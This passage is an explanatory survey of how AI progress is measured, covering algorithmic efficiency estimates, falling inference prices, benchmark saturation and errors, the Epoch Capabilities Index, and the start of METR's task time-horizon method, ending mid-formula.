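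The choice of old solvers probably mattered more. The old solvers on the team already used clause learning, in which a solver that reaches a dead end records the cause and avoids repeating it. Fichte and colleagues had also tried three other old solvers, and the best of them solved fewer than 20 problems on the 2019 computer. If those three had been the old team, software would have won easily. As with the chip prices in the previous section, the answer depends on whether the comparison includes one large jump, in this case clause learning.

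Experiments like this are rare partly because old software disappears. Fichte and colleagues write that searching for programs from 20 years ago "feels like digging through a burnt library". The source code of one of their solvers was lost, and another successful solver of the period no longer ran on current systems.

Katja Grace had made a broader comparison in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey for MIRI that included SAT, games such as chess and Go, and factoring large numbers. She found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. The SAT result is at or slightly above the top of that range.

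### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to neural networks. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and measured how many operations each needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, the most efficient model needed 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet had.

A 44-fold fall is 5.46 halvings (log₂ 44). Over seven years (84 months), that is one halving every 15.4 months, or a 1.7-fold fall per year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives 16 months, which fits a span slightly longer than seven years.

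The figure depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with a little more compute, so the gain from later methods looks small. If it is hard, early methods might need far more compute or never reach it, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later made a statistical estimate for much the same technology, computer vision. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* reports their result as a fall in required compute of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775). This is a 2.5-fold fall each year, or a halving every nine months.

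Hernandez and Brown also wrote that if efficiency started to improve only twofold every five years, they would take that as a sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For language models, researchers often fix the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, retrained nothing. They collected published results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them, beginning with a known scaling law:

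L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of either can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow with time:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year and Y₀ a reference year. If α′ is positive, a model of a given size performs a little better each year, as if it were larger. The same goes for β′ and data. The regression estimates both rates, and the growth of effective compute follows from them.

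The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall per year (1.8 to 5.3). This became the standard figure, but its uncertainty compounds over time. Over ten years, the slow end of the interval gives a 380-fold gain and the fast end a gain of about 17 million-fold.

The interval also doesn't account for the fact that developers didn't choose methods at random, so better methods may go with larger or smaller training runs. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains how this could bias the estimate. If, within a given year, the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimate is too low. If better methods go with smaller runs, the estimate is too high.

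### Sixfold or sixtyfold

Two estimates from December 2025 are considerably higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with the capability score that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. A rise in b over time is algorithmic progress, but one has to know k first, or better methods look the same as bigger training runs. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability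 fell by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

per year. The frontier score rose by 0.55 a year in all, so on this estimate better software accounts for slightly more than half of the progress.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. Llama gives k = 0.18 and a fivefold fall, Llama 2 gives 0.20 and a fourfold fall, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. With the uncertainty in each, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods for their time (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones.

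The other estimate, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten test suites, it takes the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, or a halving about every three months. A weighted average gives a 57-fold fall, which the title rounds to 60, or a halving about every two months.

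Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier even without better training methods in the usual sense, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and already know that the goal is attainable. MIRI counts both effects because followers do benefit from them. It also scores each reasoning model at its highest effort, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute for each answer.

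The slopes are erratic, ranging from a 9-fold to a 30,000-fold fall in compute per year across the score levels that count towards the weighted average. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but it is implausible that training methods improved tenfold in that week. The method also picks the lowest compute figure at each level, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated lowers the whole line. An early version gave a 200-fold fall because of a couple of wrong entries.

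In the discussion of the post, a critic argued that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their quality. Excluding them lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still expects the method to overstate progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests and test questions leak into training data. After taking other evidence into account, the author estimates 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

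DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The author predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ operations, and the critic predicted 3 × 10²³. These are 20-fold and 13-fold reductions, so their disagreement was mostly about what to call the change.

Part of the gap between 6 and 16 comes from the definition and part from the data. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues applied almost the same catch-up method to their own capability scores and got results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. So the change of definition roughly accounts for the step from 6 to 10, and the change of data for the step from 10 to 16. The step from 16 to 57 comes only from averaging the same slopes differently. The ranges are so wide that any of these steps could be noise.

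### Removing one innovation at a time

Unlike statistical estimates, ablation experiments identify which innovations produced the gains. Researchers remove one innovation from a modern model, retrain it, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small models for several well-known improvements, such as better optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training). Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Combining the improvements that individual papers claim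 would therefore overstate the total.

A factor of 7.9 is a very long way from the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for the period. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing part in scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers over a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. At an easy loss level the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a harder one 29 times. Extending the curves to a typical large training run of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) gives

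352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better split between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The published total is 3,360 before rounding. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result considerably. LSTMs might also scale better than they did here, because nobody has recently put as much effort into tuning them as into tuning transformers. Still, the reconstruction is within a factor of 6.5 of the statistical estimate, which is reasonably close given how little data the two share. The reconstruction implies a 2.1-fold gain per year and the statistical estimate 2.8-fold, but some of that difference comes from the number of years each rate covers. The statistical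 estimate's 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 halvings, which take 9.6 years at eight months each. Over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues use for their own figure, the same gain is 2.5-fold a year.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Consider a series of modern transformers of the same type, each with a larger training budget than the last. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM with the same budget grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The 63% growth comes from the larger budgets, not from any new invention. For developers with small budgets, the whole period's progress may have been as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

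This complicates effective compute, because f then depends partly on C. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a slowdown in hardware spending would reduce growth in both training compute and efficiency. Multiplying a 4.4-fold yearly growth in training compute by a 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency therefore gives 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute only while budgets keep rising at the old pace.

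### Better data

These experiments left out changes in training data, for which Gundlach and colleagues use a rough factor of at most three, based on earlier studies. Others think data matters far more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the effects of model and data changes between 2019 and 2025. The model changes were those from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2. The older dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, while the newer one was far larger and filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. The data changes contributed more, and on a simple reading, most of the progress in those years came from better data engineering.

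*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that part of the measured gain comes from aiming training at what the test suites contain. Developers trained the Chinese model Qwen3 on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but few people want that knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers data a likely source of most software progress, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

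| Estimate | Fixed result | Period | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score, frontier models | to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
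| MIRI | Capability score, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The first three rows cover only the main phase of training on large amounts of data. The last two also cover the later phases, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, so we would expect them to be higher even if progress had not sped up. A result that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 2 × 10²⁴ in two years at the 2.1-fold rate, but 4 × 10²² at the 16-fold rate. For forecasts of frontier capability, this evidence seems to support a rate between threefold and tenfold a year. For forecasts of how soon a smaller developer can copy a frontier model, the catch-up figures are the relevant ones, though they are rough.

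### The price of a fixed capability

The price of using a model at a fixed level of capability also falls over time. That price depends on hardware, the seller's profit margin and software, which here means efficiency in answering rather than in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against treating the two as one quantity just because some estimates of each are three- or fourfold a year.

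Companies usually charge by the token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell tenfold or more between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found that prices fell 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold per year at three different levels of performance.

A price per token can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. Price per token can also understate the cost of using a newer model. MIRI compares two Qwen models released seven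 and a half months apart. The newer one took a tenth of the compute to train and costs about the same per token, but it costs more to use because its answers are much longer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied prices by the tokens each model used to get the cost of running a whole test suite. They regressed the logarithm of that cost on the score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They say their result differs from Epoch AI's token-price estimates because they counted tokens, left out roughly the first year of the market, and had nearly ten times as many models per test suite.

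The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A forecaster who applies the faster rate to a capability that has been cheap for years will greatly overestimate how much its cost will fall.

*The Price of Progress* isolates software gains by using only models that anyone may download and run, since competition should keep the margins on those thin, and by dividing out the fall in hardware prices (about 1.3-fold a year). This leaves a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, puts the gain on GPQA Diamond at 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It gives this figure half the weight in its estimate of software efficiency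 and divides the other half among three training-based measures.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models became larger and produced longer reasoning. The price of a fixed capability is therefore a poor guide to what users of the best models pay.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use, from 21,024 posted prices, and estimated each model's capability from test scores. The regression is

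log price = α + β · capability + δ_t

where δ_t, one value for each month, traces how the price of a constant capability changes. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). That is a 1.7-fold fall, against the 5- to 10-fold in *The Price of Progress*. An index that only follows each existing model's own price would have recorded a fall of 7%, because sellers seldom cut prices. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more for similar money.

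The period Zhu covers probably explains more of the difference than averaging does. Zhu includes every model on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest at each level, but the prices of the cheapest models in Zhu's data also fell slowly, by 0.46 a year (1.6-fold) among models above the median capability and 0.84 (2.3-fold) among those in the top quarter. The index fell in a few steps during 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, and did not fall from January to July 2026. Like the first Epoch AI figures, it measures the price of tokens, not of finished work.

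The capability scale is another source of doubt. Zhu found signs that six of the ten test suites anchoring the scale had leaked into training data. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the rate of decline in one version of the index from 0.89 to 0.38. The index depends on the gaps between models as well as their order, and the leaked tests distort those gaps.

Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. Emberson and Roodman (2026), at Epoch AI, had estimated that it fell 13-fold per year since 2023. Zhu's data can't confirm or refute that estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models behind it and apply token counts from mid-2026 to every earlier month. *The Price of Progress* is the closest independent check. It estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold per year, but covers only part of the same period.

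## Test scores gathered from published results

The efficiency and price estimates above depend on test scores, most of which come from papers, model announcements and leaderboards. A laboratory usually publishes a few results for its newest system and then turns to the next one. To calculate a historical rate of progress from these results, someone has to collect them for years, decide which are comparable, and work around test suites that become too easy.

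### How people collected the scores

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, started its AI Progress Measurement project. Its staff searched the research literature, listed the problems researchers were working on and the metrics they used, and plotted published scores by date in a public notebook that anyone could extend. The AI Index, a yearly report compiled at Stanford University since 2017, reports test scores alongside figures on publications, investment and jobs. Papers with Code collected results on a larger scale. Its contributors linked papers to their code and entered the results in public leaderboards, one for each task and dataset. Its owner, Meta, closed the site in July 2025.

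Unlike these, Epoch AI's database includes results from tests that Epoch AI runs itself. It also includes scores from developers and independent leaderboards, which were produced under less uniform conditions. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from this database, covering 179 models and 38 suites, to calculate the capability scores behind their efficiency estimate. Testing every model on every suite would give 6,802 results, so about four fifths are missing. The gaps aren't random, because a result appears only if someone thought the model worth testing on that suite and then released the score.

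Bibliometric studies collect statistics about the publications themselves. They count AI papers and patents by year, country and company, and track citations and the spread of keywords. These counts show where effort is going but measure progress poorly. The number of papers rises when more students enter the field, and the number of patents rises when companies seek protection against each other. Both counts can also fall while the technology improves, if companies stop publishing their methods.

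### Which results get reported

A method that doesn't beat the best known score seldom gets published. Published results are therefore mostly a series of record scores, which rise partly by luck as more people try. Suppose ten equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will on average be 1.5 points above the methods' true level. With 100 such methods, it will be 2.5 points above, so a tenfold increase in the number of methods would raise the best score by a point even if the methods were no better.

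Developers also choose which test suites to mention in an announcement. Epoch AI acknowledges that such scores may be cherry-picked. To reduce this bias, it relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards, because results from both are published regardless of how well a model scores.

Two companies' models may be tested under different conditions even in the same comparison. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a suite of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Including those nine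 could move Fable's average by a few points, a good part of the gap.

Like the measurement errors discussed earlier, this kind of bias would have little effect on a historical rate if it were constant, but reporting habits change. If the early scores in a series come from academics who ran a method once, and the later ones from companies that tried several settings and published the best result, some of the rise in scores comes from the extra attempts.

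### One model, several scores

Small choices in running a test can affect a score as much as a new model version. The Decoder describes an Epoch AI comparison of four software libraries that researchers use to run tests. The libraries word their prompts differently and use different temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. One library sets the temperature at 0, another at 0.5 and a third at 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

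Scores vary more on tasks that take a model many steps. For these, testers run the model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools and passes the results back. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, switching only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11%.

A far larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a suite of interactive puzzles whose rules the system has to discover by trial and error. Humans can solve all the puzzles. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the suite, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long session. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score.

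Both results are genuine but belong in separate series. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Its best verified scores had been 0.5% in the spring and 30.2%, by Claude Opus 5, in late July, so the record on the standard harness rose by 32.5 points between July and September. Including the 99.9% in that series would make the rise 69.7 points, more than half of it due to the harness. The higher figure is relevant to what people can get out of the model with good software around it. Tracking that over time would require giving earlier models equally well-fitted software, which nobody seems to have done systematically.

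In its own tests, Epoch AI keeps conditions as constant as it can. It uses each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), and it publishes its task definitions and logs of what the models wrote. Constant conditions make comparisons fairer, but one prompt may still suit some models better than others. According to the trade site AIgazine, the Epoch Capabilities Index now uses each model's strongest result across settings. This gets closer to what a model can do at its best, but it favors models tested in more settings.

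### Saturation

A test suite can distinguish two models only while neither scores close to 0% or 100%. Once the best model scores 98%, the next one can gain at most two points, however much better it is, so a line through the scores flattens even if models keep improving.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott and colleagues analyzed data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large fraction approached saturation quickly, and many others never came into wide use. Scores on a task could also rise in unforeseen bursts. A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for a long-term forecast, because its useful life is short and much of the gain may come in a few jumps.

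That was before the current generation of language models, and harder suites haven't solved the problem. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest set, at research level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, or two or three problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 went from too hard to too easy in about 14 months. A trend fitted in its first months would have relied on very few solved problems, and scores now have almost no room to rise.

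### Faulty questions

Epoch AI released the corrected set, version 2 of FrontierMath, on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the audit as a systematic review with AI assistance. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores and left their ranking mostly unchanged.

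So the 5% and the 97.6% aren't strictly scores on the same test. As a rough estimate, suppose that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, that no model could get credit for them, and that the early models would have done as well on the corrected versions as on the rest. Their 5% would then become 5 / 0.58, or about 9%, so the correction could explain only a small part of the rise. It would have a larger effect on high scores. Under the same assumptions, no model could have scored above 58% on the old set, and scores would have levelled off entirely because of the answer key.

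SWE-bench Verified has a similar history. "Verified" refers to a round of checking that OpenAI published in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the suite) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the suite) had test cases that rejected correct solutions, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might still have scored only about 84%. A model could score higher by happening to write its solution in the expected form, or by having seen that solution in training. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems, and said the suite had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the suite "Flawed" in September.

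Tests that reject correct answers lower the scores of strong models, while leaked answers raise them, and the two effects need not cancel in any given year. They can also change how models rank. Stanford (2025), which describes researchers there searching test suites for what they call "fantastic bugs", warns that errors can promote weaker models and penalise better ones, and that developers use these scores when they allocate money. Eriksson (2025), a review of weaknesses in testing practice, considers the trust that people place in such scores disproportionate.

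### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many suites

Since no suite lasts long, a long record has to be joined together from many short ones, much as Nordhaus joined several measures of computing speed. Ho and colleagues do this with a statistical model, which Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each AI model m has a capability C, and each suite b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

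score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals the suite's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The prediction is close to 100% when capability is far above the difficulty and close to 0% when it is far below. The slope is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes models from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

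The formula is close to the one for chess ratings, but it compares an AI model with a test suite that has its own rating, rather than with another model.

The formula doesn't include time or computing power, so any trend over the years has to come from the scores. Ho and colleagues fit it by choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so the team sets one suite's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 as a reference. That suite is WinoGrande, an older set of questions about which noun a sentence refers to.

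In an invented example of how the joining works, suite A is the easy reference suite, suite B is newer and harder, and only models Q and R have scores on both.

| Model | Suite A | Suite B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| S | not tested | 88% | 3 |

Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), inverts the S-curve. Suite A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, so the log-odds of the scores on A equal the capabilities of P, Q and R, which are 0, 1 and 2. R scored 50% on suite B, so B's difficulty must equal R's capability, 2. Q scored 12% on B, which has log-odds of −2, so α · (1 − 2) = −2 and B's slope, α, is 2. S scored 88% on B, which has log-odds of 2, so 2 · (C − 2) = 2 and S's capability, C, is 3. P and S never took the same test, but both are now on one scale, and the model predicts that S would have scored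 95% on A and P about 2% on B.

Both shared models were needed, because one alone couldn't have determined B's difficulty and slope. The result is also sensitive to small changes in scores near the ceiling of an old suite. If R had scored 92% on suite A instead of 88%, its capability would be 2.4, B would look harder and less steep, and S, the newest model, would move from 3 to 3.9. A single odd result matters much less among 1,324 scores, but the weakness remains wherever few models connect an older group of suites to a newer one.

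Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new suites. Ho and colleagues suspected they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because almost every model was still scoring on the flat bottom of the curve. They ranked FrontierMath Tier 4 among the hardest suites, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it nine months after they published.

The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. But guessing gives an average of 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and even a perfect model scores below 100% on a suite with faulty questions.

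Epoch AI rescales the models' capability scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has an index value of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150. A model needs results on at least four test suites to get an index value.

### How fast the index has risen

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart in their fit and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points and the best models gain about 13 points a year.

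Capability growth of 0.55 units a year helps explain why test suites saturate so fast. For a score to rise from 10% to 90%, capability has to grow by 4.4 / α units, where α is the suite's slope, and this takes about 8 / α years. That is about eight years for a suite with WinoGrande's slope and two years for one four times as steep. To get a longer record, test builders can include questions of widely varying difficulty.

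The rates cited earlier, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, are the slopes of two lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026. One is fitted to 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), the other to ten non-reasoning models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). When o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was almost five points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

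The slower rate depends a good deal on its baseline window. GPT-4 had an index value of 126.2, and nearly a year later the record was Claude 3 Opus at 126.5. Over the next twelve months, the non-reasoning record rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Much of the gap between 6 and 14 points a year thus comes from the flat year after GPT-4, and progress had sped up before the first reasoning model came out. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024, five months before o1-mini. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by 11 or 12 points a year. In a three-year forecast, using that average instead of the recent 14 lowers the result by about eight points, or roughly seven months of progress at the faster rate.

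The index's newest values fit the faster line well. On 1 September 2026 the record had stood at 162.5 since June, nearly three points below the line, which could easily have looked like a slowdown. Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports a score of 166 for it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, against a predicted 165.3 and a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. This is weak support for the trend, because it is a single result, the range is nine points wide, and the model came out only three months after the last one used to fit the line. It does show that a few months without a record mean little. The line reaches 168 in mid-November, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1.

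A constant yearly gain in points is linear growth only on the index's own scale. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on that scale, but warns that other quantities people care about may not rise in proportion.

### What happens with other suites

Ho and colleagues varied the minimum number of suites that a model needed for inclusion in the index, and their results stayed very similar. The formula predicts individual scores fairly well. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation between models on suites with more than 25 results, and 81% on suites with more than 40.

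These checks don't resolve the main worry, because they all use the same pool of suites, which Ho and colleagues think leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If AI has improved faster in those fields than elsewhere, the index has risen faster than a broader one would have. The weighting is also partly arbitrary. Splitting one suite into two equally difficult halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions or answers.

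A rival index shows how much the choice of tests can matter near the top. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* covers three versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, all published within about a week in September 2026. In the first, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become saturated, and added new tests, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added more tests, and both models scored 53. Neither model had changed, but joining the published values into one series would show Fable 5.1 losing 13 points in a week.

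The ECI avoids that break by refitting all models and suites together whenever new data arrive, which keeps old and new values on one scale but changes past values. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one. Such revisions are small compared with a trend of 14 points a year, at which one point is less than a month of progress. They matter more for rankings, because the leading models are so close. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are within a point of each other, and each has a 90% interval about six points wide, so their order is much less certain than the rate at which the leading models have improved.

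Leaked questions are harder to correct for, because they can distort the rate while leaving the order nearly unchanged, as in Zhu's price index. Artificial Analysis now keeps more questions secret, having raised the share of private test sets in its index from 20% to 45% over the same three versions. That should make new scores more trustworthy, but it can't correct the older scores in any record.

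### What one number hides

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software from the test suites in each field, on the same scale as the general index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall, two points below Astra, but leads in software with 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. A forecast about software engineers based on the general index would therefore start from the wrong score, and perhaps also from the wrong leading model.

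In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored below the prediction and Gemini models scored above it. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

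The index also leaves out speed and price, and it covers only the kinds of work in the suites. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that topped the ECI at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is an impression from comments, not a measurement, but it concerns a skill that a suite of precisely stated questions hardly tests.

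## Task length measured in human working time

A ten-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show which jobs a model has learned to do. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a unit that has meaning outside the tests, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

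### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. A program scores every task.

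METR timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and were paid to attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded, so the lengths describe only the people who succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

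Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For every model, METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

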